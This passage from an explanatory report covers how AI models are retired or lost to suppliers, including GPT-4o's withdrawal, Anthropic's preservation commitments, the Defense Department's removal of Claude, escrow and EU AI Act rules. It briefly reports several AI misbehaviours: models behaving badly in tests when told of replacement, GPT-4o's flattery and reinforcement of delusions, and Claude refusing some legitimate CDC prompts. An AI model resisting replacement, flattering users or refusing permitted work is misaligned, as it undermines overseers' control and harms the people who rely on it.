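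Even a clear shutdown date can leave customers unsure what will stop working. In a forum post titled *Clarification needed*, a developer who used a dated version of GPT-5 mini in production asked whether OpenAI would shut down only that version or the undated name too. OpenAI's shutdown list includes both.

Customers who have adapted a model have more to replace. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune models, or train them further on the customer's own examples, and it shuts down each fine-tuned model with the model it came from. On 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down, OpenAI will stop letting the last eligible customers start new fine-tuning jobs. A firm that has fine-tuned GPT-4o must train a replacement before 6 January, manage with prompts or go to another supplier.

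Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Google describes retired models on its cloud service as permanently deactivated. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's retirement policy includes a promise to keep the weights.

### The two retirements of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users until OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, it lost GPT-4o and seven other models. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The change affected only ChatGPT, so programs that used GPT-4o through the API kept working.

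OpenAI replaced its menu of models, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess", with a router, a program that chose one of several GPT-5 models for each request. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that users mourned models that had served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Developers complained of worse performance, and many users disliked losing control over which model answered them. The router also had faults, which OpenAI said it fixed. The backlash was therefore partly about a poor launch and does not reflect only how much people valued GPT-4o.

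Still, some users had specific reasons for wanting the old model. Willison quotes one who accepted that GPT-5 was designed to be stronger at coding and complex reasoning, but who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and long conversations. A company that compares two models on coding and reasoning tests could easily miss what this user lost.

The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and Altman wrote that if OpenAI ever retired it, "we will give plenty of notice".

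On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had previously restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust their tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

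ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is about 700,000 people. The number of people using GPT-4o may have been quite different, because OpenAI's percentage is for daily use and its user numbers had probably changed since August. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI included them in the total, the share among people who had a choice was higher than 0.1%.

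Fifteen days is also short for "plenty of notice", although users had known since August that OpenAI was watching usage to decide how long to keep the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Other custom GPTs moved automatically to newer models.

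There was a safety argument for retiring GPT-4o, though OpenAI did not include it among its reasons in January 2026. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic, Terre, argued that training on people's ratings had made GPT-4o prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem.

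Terre's last point would also apply to tools that are merely useful, because users protest when they lose those too. But if some people did depend on the model, removing it suddenly could hurt them as well. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, made this point about people who had come to rely on ChatGPT for advice about their lives. The safety case therefore supports warning users before retiring such a model and helping those most attached to it. It is no reason to deny researchers access to the old version, which they may need to study what went wrong.

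### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

In November 2025, three months after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, Anthropic published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. The company promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least the company's lifetime. The promise does not guarantee that the weights will be preserved if Anthropic closes.

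Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use when deprecating it, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models. It does not commit to acting on those preferences. It tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were generally neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview and more support for users. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page for people moving between models.

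It gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones. Some models have also behaved badly in tests when told that they would be replaced. Finally, and "most speculatively" in its words, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic has since gone further with one model, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its Claude app and to developers who ask for it. Opus 3's interview also included a request for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic began publishing the model's weekly essays, which staff review but do not edit. The company did not promise to do the same for other models, and it has since retired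 seven more from its API. It still hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

### Cost and welfare

Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Running a model costs far more than storing it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, or two terabytes. Storing them at $20 per terabyte a month costs $480 a year. To answer requests immediately, the model has to stay loaded on perhaps 16 specialised chips, which at $3 an hour each cost about $420,000 a year even if nobody uses the model. Loading it for one day a month would cost about $14,000 a year.

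In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz calls the commitments "excellent first steps" but says much more needs to be done, especially to preserve some form of access. Commenters on the LessWrong version questioned the cost argument. One pointed out that OpenAI had around 100 models in its API. Another thought that running an old model once a month would need very little computing power, unless its supporting software was hard to reinstall.

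OpenAI's long list does not refute Anthropic's argument, because OpenAI may have paid more. It is also cutting the list, with 34 entries due to shut down between December 2026 and April 2027. Occasional access is more promising. An agency that wants to check an old decision can wait until the model is next loaded, so its supplier would not have to keep the model running all month. Routing may also reduce waste. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whom Goldman interviewed, points out that a router can send simple questions to older models, which lets the company keep using models it has already paid to train.

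In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom asks why preserving weights matters. Users' and researchers' interests seem to be enough reason. Storage is cheap, deletion is permanent, and someone may later need the model to investigate a fault or repeat an experiment. People who think models have no experiences can therefore still support a promise to preserve weights.

The interviews and essays are harder to justify without the welfare argument. They may teach Anthropic something about how its models behave, but the company says the answers depend on the context of the conversation. A sceptic could reasonably say that staff would do more good by spending the same time helping customers test a replacement. The welfare argument is that nobody knows whether models have morally relevant experiences, and that a few interviews are a precaution that takes little effort. This is persuasive while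 the effort stays small, but it would be much less so if a model's stated preferences began to delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model or to take priority over users' practical need for an older one.

### What breaks when the model changes

When a company retires a model, the programs that use it may stop working or may continue with a different model. Anthropic's API returns an error when a program requests a retired model. The error can stop a service, but the owner learns that something has changed. Google often redirects Gemini API requests for a retired model to a newer one. The service may then keep running, but its decisions could change without the owner noticing.

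Redirection does not always prevent failures either. Since 1 December 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which handles some settings and tool calls differently. Google warned developers that these were breaking changes, so some redirected requests may fail. Google expects the move from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon to be easier because both models accept the same requests. But Carbon may do more reasoning before it answers, so Google advises developers to check their spending limits and how long their programs wait for a reply.

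Prompts often need to be revised too, because they contain corrections for the old model's mistakes. *Gemini migration guide*, a post on Google's developer forum, advises developers to change their prompts or fine-tune the new model if performance drops.

A change in a model's output format can also break programs that read the output. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave the same programming problems to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the later version put formatting marks around its code. A person could have ignored the marks, but a program that expected only code would have failed.

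Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, add more names and formats that can change. In September 2026 Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version that used different names for most of its tools. For example, "write_file" became "write_to_file". Developers who ran the tools on their own computers had 18 days to change their programs before Google was due to shut down the old version.

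As with credit scores, a threshold chosen for the old model may be wrong for the new one without triggering an error message. A benefits office could then start investigating more people even though nobody changed its policy.

Some companies have to reprocess their archives when an embedding model is retired. Such a model turns each document into a list of numbers, and a search program finds similar documents by comparing the lists. Lists from different models are generally not comparable, so a firm with 10 million documents may have to process them all again. When Google retired a preview of its Gemini Embedding 2 model in November 2026, it told developers they could keep their existing lists because the final version represented documents in the same way.

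Retiring models also makes published research harder to repeat. If a study began testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its release in September 2025, collected data for five months and took another ten to be published, it would appear after Anthropic had retired the model. Other researchers could not then repeat the test through Anthropic's API. Even with a newer model, they may be unable to use the original settings. Many researchers set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that their results are more repeatable. Anthropic removed that setting from the latest version of its API in October 2026, and Google has deprecated it.

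### Testing a successor

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. This is a small version of the parallel running that banks use. Customers can do it only while the old model is available.

Suppose a benefits service takes 500 recent cases at random and runs them through the old and new models. The decision changes in 20 cases, or 4%. If the service makes 100,000 decisions a month, it should expect about 4,000 of them to come out differently after the switch.

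The estimate has a sampling error, because another 500 cases would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500) = 0.0088, or about 0.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2.3% to 5.7%. The service should plan for between 2,300 and 5,700 changed decisions a month. Halving that range would take about 2,000 test cases.

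A changed decision may be better or worse, so staff need to examine all 20 cases. They might find that the new model was right in 14 and wrong in six. The switch would then correct about 2,800 decisions a month and introduce about 1,200 new errors. Six cases are very few to judge from, so the true number of new errors could be between about 400 and 2,600. The new model would probably be better overall, but it would wrong some people whom the old model had treated correctly. If those people had something in common, such as an unusual work history, the service would have a serious problem that the total would not show.

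A random sample can easily miss changes in such a group. If its members account for 2% of claims, a sample of 500 will contain about ten of them. Even if none of those ten decisions changed, the true rate of change in the group could be as high as 26%. The service should therefore add cases from groups it has reason to worry about.

The service should also run the old model twice on the same cases. Language models can give different answers to identical requests, so the new model may not have caused all 20 changes. If the old model's decisions change in 1% of cases between runs, the service should expect some variation whether or not it switches.

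These tests can run in an afternoon, but the rest of the work takes longer. Google advises customers to get approval from their security, risk and compliance teams early, especially in healthcare and finance. The 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon would give a hospital or bank very little time to get those approvals, review changed decisions, rewrite prompts and test again. Six months is more realistic, but a customer who has to do this every 15 months will spend a large part of each model's life preparing for the next one.

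Frequent replacement has an advantage over the way public agencies treat legacy systems. A team that changes its model every year has to keep its tests up to date and remember how to make the switch, and the benefit offices of 2020 had little of that practice. But the team gets this practice only if it tests each change properly, and a customer whose requests Google redirects automatically may never do so.

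### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, such as Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026. Google can stop offering Gemma through its own service, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, which keep working without any connection to Google. People can also fine-tune these copies, rename them and share the results, so the maker may not know how many versions exist or who uses them.

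For some users, this permanence solves the problems of forced retirement. A laboratory can repeat an experiment years later, and an agency can rerun an old decision on the exact model it used, if it has kept the prompt, settings and supporting software. No supplier can make the agency switch models in 14 days. But the agency takes on the responsibilities of any owner of old software, such as finding staff who can keep the model running on new machines.

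The same permanence makes known faults much harder to correct. Suppose researchers discover that a model gives dangerous advice about combining two common medicines. A company that runs the model itself can change it, block the question or withdraw the model, and the correction reaches every customer. OpenAI's policy allows it to shorten the notice period in such cases. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and a warning, and ask download sites to remove the old one, but it cannot make anyone install the correction. It may not be able to warn everyone directly, because people often pass copies on.

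Responsible organisations will probably update if they hear about the fault. Organisations that have forgotten which model their software contains will not, and neither will anyone who finds the fault useful. A maker can change the licence for future versions, but a licence does not stop people willing to break it.

A maker therefore needs to find serious faults before it releases the weights. It could offer the model only through its own service for several months, while the model can still be withdrawn, and then publish the weights. This would give users time to find faults that the maker's tests missed, though they would not find them all. Organisations that install open-weight models can help by keeping a list of where they use each one, so that they can act on a warning.

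The lesson for AI is that customers need enough notice before a model is retired to compare it with its successor on their own cases and fix any problems they find. They should also record the model version, prompt, input and output for each important decision, and their contracts should let them run the retired model occasionally. If a claimant appeals a decision a year later, staff can then investigate it with the model that was used at the time.

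## When the supplier of an AI system disappears or is cut off

A company that retires a model usually offers a newer one and is still there to help customers switch. Customers are much worse off if the company closes, or if a government orders them to stop using its products. In two such cases, no replacement was ready. In December 2024 a robot maker told families that their children's robots would probably stop working within days. In 2026 the US Defense Department had six months to remove a model that it and its contractors had built into many systems.

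### Moxie

Moxie was a companion robot for children made by the American company Embodied. It told stories, asked questions and learned about its owner. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) explains that these functions required a constant connection to an AI system on the internet, so Embodied's closure would cut the robots off from it.

Embodied told owners in its *Closing FAQs* that its main investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. It said that nobody could run Moxie without the company's servers, but it could not say exactly when Moxie would stop working. It offered no repairs, refunds or staff to answer questions, though it hoped to refund recent buyers if somebody bought the business. It provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

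That last answer was too pessimistic. According to Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots*, Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, soon announced that former technical staff were developing OpenMoxie, a program that would do part of the servers' work on a computer in the owner's home. But each robot first needed a final update over the internet, and Embodied's letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, told them to install it before the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. If the servers had closed within days, as Embodied first expected, owners could not have received the update this way.

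According to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project, owners needed a home computer, the program Docker and a paid account with OpenAI, whose models would turn the child's speech into text and write Moxie's replies. The parents' app and several newer activities were missing, but parents could now write simple conversations of their own. Embodied offered no help and sent people to a Reddit forum. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* points out that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to complete the setup.

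The owners who succeeded still depended on a supplier. If OpenAI retires a model that OpenMoxie uses, a volunteer has to adapt the program.

Another company later bought the rights to Moxie and began reactivating old robots for $39 a month. It did not receive the children's data, although Embodied had said that data would pass to any buyer. This protected the children's privacy, but a reactivated Moxie has no memory of the child it used to talk to, and some families had valued that memory most.

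### Second Sight's retinal implants

An implant that loses its supplier is harder to put aside than a household robot. More than 350 blind people had retinal implants from Second Sight, an American company whose Argus II system sent images from a camera to electrodes inside the eye. The company stopped making the system in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that one user learned of the layoffs by phoning a therapist at the company, who had just lost their job and said the promised software upgrades would not come. Second Sight later merged with another business, so it never entirely disappeared, but its users had spent years without reliable support or repairs.

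The Argus II was not an AI system, but its history shows that some duties to users last longer than a company's interest in a product, and somebody has to pay for them. Suppose 350 people need a support team for 20 years, at $600,000 a year. The total is $12 million, or about $34,000 per implant, before spare parts. A company can set this money aside with an independent trustee while it still has sales to make, but probably not when it is about to close.

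### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Defense Department cut off Anthropic while the company was still in business and willing to keep supplying it. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. The government also bought contractors' products that contained Claude or were built using it. One important use was in Maven, a system for analysing intelligence data.

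The Defense Department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's final refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which could prevent military suppliers from working with it (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*).

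On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made the deadline 2 September. The 6 March date comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of a later court ruling. The department still needed Claude in the meantime and required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued in court that this requirement contradicted the claim that Claude was a security risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

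The department missed the deadline by between eight days and about five weeks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved. He also told reporters that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

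Seven months is still quick compared with the years banks needed to replace their core systems. The department had three advantages that Embodied's customers lacked: other companies already sold capable models, Maven itself stayed in place while the model inside it changed, and the old supplier kept working during the move.

It is harder to tell how well the replacements work. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the dispute and had reason to call the move a success. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That official was complaining mainly about missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the remark is weak evidence about the new models. No test of the old and new models on the same military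 work seems to be public.

Michael conceded that the department should not have relied on a single model, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the government's measures while the case continued. The administration then took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. But she also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

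The other designation rests on a broader law from 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the decision lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would. A win would clear Anthropic's name and reopen work with defence contractors, but it would not require the department to buy Claude again.

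The judges disagreed about whether the risk from a supplier includes its power over future versions. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a copy of Claude running on a national security system, and that it enforced its restrictions only by contract. The majority in Washington rejected a similar argument, replying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage, not restrictions that a contractor states openly.

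Henderson's reading of the law may prevail, but the majority made a practical point that applies to any customer: a supplier that cannot switch off its current model still decides what the next one will do.

### Why a copy of the weights is not enough

Software escrow is the traditional protection against losing a supplier. The supplier deposits its source code and build instructions with an independent agent, and updates the deposit after each major change. The contract lists the events that allow the agent to release the code to the customer, such as bankruptcy or a failure to provide support. Careful customers also pay the agent to build the program from the deposit, so that any missing files are found while the supplier can still easily replace them.

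An AI company could deposit a model's weights in the same way. This would go further than Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights, which lasts only as long as the company does. Suppose, though, that a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records and the supplier goes bankrupt. The agent hands over a two-terabyte file containing a trillion weights, but the hospital cannot summarise records with that file alone.

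To run the model, the hospital first needs serving software, which spreads the weights across many chips, converts text into the numerical codes the model learned from, and converts the output back into text. If the hospital formats its requests slightly differently than the supplier did, the model may still answer, but less accurately and without an error message.

The hospital also needs suitable chips. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the 2,000 gigabytes of weights takes at least 15 of them, and the records being processed need memory too. If the supplier used a different maker's chips, engineers may have to rewrite part of the serving software.

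Safety filters are often separate programs that check requests and answers, so a deposit of weights does not include them. The hospital would have to build its own and adjust them to medical work, which takes some care even with the supplier's help. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

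Staff also need an evaluation set, which is a set of test cases with agreed good answers, to check whether the rebuilt service works as well as the old one. They need a licence to run and modify the model, but the supplier may have used other companies' software that it had no right to pass on.

Above all, the hospital needs people who know the system. Naur's compiler programmers struggled even with full documentation and the original team's advice, and a hospital with a file of weights would have much less to work from. Former Embodied staff could write OpenMoxie because they knew how the robot and its servers communicated. An escrow contract could name a few engineers and set aside money to pay them for several months after a release, though it could not force them to accept the work.

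AI companies can reasonably object to escrow because model weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and each deposit gives thieves another place to steal them from. Encrypting the weights and giving the key to a second escrow agent would reduce the risk, but many suppliers would probably still agree to escrow only for their largest customers.

### Four safeguards compared

Escrow would not have helped the Defense Department at all, because its own order covered every Anthropic product, including any copy in storage. Other safeguards protect against different failures:

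| Safeguard | What it costs | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Agent's fees, regular deposits and test builds | A ban on the product; the weeks or months needed to rebuild the service |
| Second supplier | Testing and maintaining prompts for two models, and paying for both | A failure that affects both suppliers, such as the loss of a shared data centre; a shortage of capacity when many customers switch at once |
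| Open-weight fallback | Chips or rented computers, engineers, and the customer's own filters and tests | Tasks that need a stronger model; faults that nobody has a duty to correct |
| Manual procedure kept in practice | Staff time and regular training | Most of the volume, and any task that people cannot do fast enough |

A second supplier is the best protection for most organisations that use general-purpose language models, but only if staff use it regularly. If the benefits service that makes 100,000 decisions a month gives 5% of them to a second supplier's model, staff see how that model handles 5,000 real cases a month and notice when an update breaks a prompt. If the first supplier fails, the second has to handle 20 times as many cases as the day before, so the service should pay to reserve that capacity in its contract.

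If both suppliers fail or withdraw, the organisation can use an open-weight model on its own computers. This model may be weaker than the usual one, but it can often do the simpler part of the work. The organisation has to keep it ready, because engineers who first install it during an emergency will face much the same problems as the hospital with its escrowed weights.

Manual work is the only one of the four options that needs no model, but people can handle only a limited number of cases, as the UK's flight-planning failure showed. At 15 minutes a case, the benefits service's 100,000 decisions would take 25,000 hours, or a month's work for about 180 people. If 5% of claimants urgently need money, nine people could handle their cases while the other claimants wait. Those nine need to decide some cases without AI every month, or they will gradually forget the rules and lose confidence in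 applying them.

Escrow is most useful when nobody else makes the product. A benefits office can buy another language model, but no other company could easily take over a Moxie robot or a retinal implant. For such products, the deposit should include the server software, the device's update keys and money for support. Some financial firms are legally required to plan their exit from important suppliers, but parents who buy a robot cannot negotiate such a plan, so the maker has to prepare one before the first sale.

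An organisation is best placed to name a successor to its AI system and rehearse the handover while the supplier is still available. Once a year, it could block its main model for a day on a test copy of the service, run recent cases through the successor, and record what fails and how long the switch takes. Staff can then ask the supplier about anything they could not work out themselves.

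## What rules require on documentation, retirement and handover

EU law requires banks to plan for the loss of an important technology supplier. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires detailed records before a high-risk system enters service but contains much less about how to retire one. It also exempts many older systems until someone changes them significantly, which gives their owners a reason to leave them alone.

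### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits, and AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product such as a medical device. The main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name.

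Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system enters the market and to keep it up to date. *Annex IV*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the required contents. The provider must describe the system's purpose, its connections to other software, the origin of its training data and its accuracy for particular groups of people. The provider must also record the reasons and assumptions behind key design choices, the trade-offs made and the changes since launch, and include signed and dated test reports.

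A file like this would be better than most of the records in the earlier cases. TSB, for example, accepted configuration documents that could not show whether its supplier had followed the design. But none of Annex IV's nine headings covers when to retire the system, what should replace it or how to hand it over.

*Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system enters the market or service. If a system starts work in January 2028 and runs for 15 years, the duty will end five years before the system does. The provider keeps the file for regulators, so a customer's maintenance staff may never see it. If the provider goes bankrupt, each member state decides how the file stays available. Automatic logs need to be kept for only six months, which may be too short for a claimant who appeals after a year.

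Standard Intelligence's compliance guide *End of life* explains that Article 20 of the Act requires a provider whose system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform customers. But the Act sets no notice period for a provider that wants to stop supporting a compliant system.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

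### Why it can be cheaper to leave an old system alone

Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the new duties begin will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calling this "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside it indefinitely.

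The exemption also covers future sales. The amendment's explanatory text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the date may keep selling the same model with no new duties as long as the design stays the same. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high level overviews* points out that product-safety laws generally set a final date after which non-compliant products must leave the market.

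An example with invented figures shows the incentive. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that wrongly rejects some qualified applicants. Correcting the fault would cost €30,000 and bring in €100,000 of extra business, while complying with the Act would cost €150,000. Under Article 111, the company has to comply only if it makes the correction, so it would lose €80,000 by making it. If every old system had to comply by a fixed date, a company that wanted to keep selling the tool would pay the €150,000 either way, and the correction would earn it €70,000.

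More generally, if an improvement is worth B and costs I, and compliance costs C, the improvement pays when:

- B > I + C, if the improvement triggers the Act's duties
- B > I, if the duties apply anyway

The first condition holds only if the improvement counts as a significant change. According to Recital 177 of the Act, that term means in substance the same as "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, and that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

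The boundary of what counts as a substantial change is unclear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer's hiring tool. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is harder to classify routine retraining on the past year's applications, new scoring weights or a newer language model inside the tool. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines. The paper appeared in a series that Apple, Microsoft and other companies supported or advised. These companies would benefit from a clear and generous boundary, but the paper's examples are ordinary maintenance tasks.

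Owners of exempt systems also face uncertainty about which improvements regulators would allow. Their systems will usually have had no conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no list of planned changes to check an improvement against. A cautious owner may therefore avoid even a change that regulators would have allowed.

Customers also have a reason not to improve systems they have bought. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A retailer that improves a hiring tool might therefore have to document design choices that another company made years earlier. EU guidance on products in general lets a company reuse tests of the parts a modification does not affect, but the owner of an old system may have no suitable tests.

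For new systems, the Act gives providers a better incentive to document how they expect the system to change. If a provider includes a planned update in the first assessment, it can make that update later without another assessment.

Even a planned update to one system can cause problems in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update makes the scores more accurate but also shifts them, so the alarms become less reliable. The rules may not require a new assessment of either system, because the update was planned and nobody changed the alarm system. The mortgage industry had the same problem when it used a better credit score with tables built for the old one.

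### What limits the incentive

Article 111 supports the critics, but mainly for private-sector systems. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. (Soares gives 31 December 2030, which is the deadline for the EU's own large IT systems.) A benefits agency that left its system unchanged could therefore delay compliance by two years and eight months at most.

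The Act's bans on certain uses of AI also apply to old systems, as do data protection and discrimination law. Makers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 must comply with it by 2 August 2027, even if the model has not changed.

Many systems also cannot stay unchanged. A hiring tool built on a language model rented from an AI company may need a new model after 15 months, and the replacement could count as a significant change. The incentive to leave a system unchanged is strongest when its owner can freeze it, as with a simple scoring model or an open-weight model on the owner's computers. These systems are the most likely to become legacy systems, because no supplier forces the owner to practise replacing them.

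The exemption has a reasonable purpose, which Recital 177 describes as legal certainty and continuity for people who use these systems. Without it, a hospital might have to switch off a useful tool because its maker could not finish the paperwork in time. But lawmakers could have met most of that concern by giving private owners a later fixed date, as they did for public authorities. The duties have not begun, so nobody can yet know how many owners will delay improvements.

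### American guidance and European exit plans

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to have processes for retiring AI systems safely, without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy (Govern 1.7). Govern 1.7 is a single sentence and prescribes no steps. NIST also asks organisations to decide who is responsible for replacing or deactivating a system that does not perform as intended (Manage 2.4). *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) treats Manage 2.4 as a high priority for developers of large models.

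NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, is more specific. When retiring a system, an organisation should consider how long it must keep data, whether data could leak afterwards, which other systems depend on the one being retired, and users' "emotional entanglement" with it. This voluntary advice came a year before OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

US federal agencies have firmer instructions, set out in two memoranda on AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under M-25-21, agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as decisions about government benefits. These practices include testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Under M-25-22, which covers purchasing,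 agencies are to protect themselves against lock-in through contract terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear.

These instructions cover AI that performs badly and contracts that are hard to leave. They help less with a system that works well but that staff can no longer explain. They also exclude national security systems, so they would not have prepared the Defense Department to remove Claude from its classified networks.

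The most demanding exit rules are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm must have an exit plan for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its clients. It must also identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

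The rule does not mention model weights, prompts or test cases, so a bank that relies on a language model has to work out for itself what testing is sufficient.

### What model cards leave out

AI developers already publish some documentation voluntarily. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in 2019, as a short document on a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups and its limitations. System cards are often longer and describe the safety tests a company ran before release. Both mainly help people decide whether to use a model now. Somebody who has to change or retire a system in twenty years needs other information as well:

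| What a maintainer needs | Typical model or system card | EU technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
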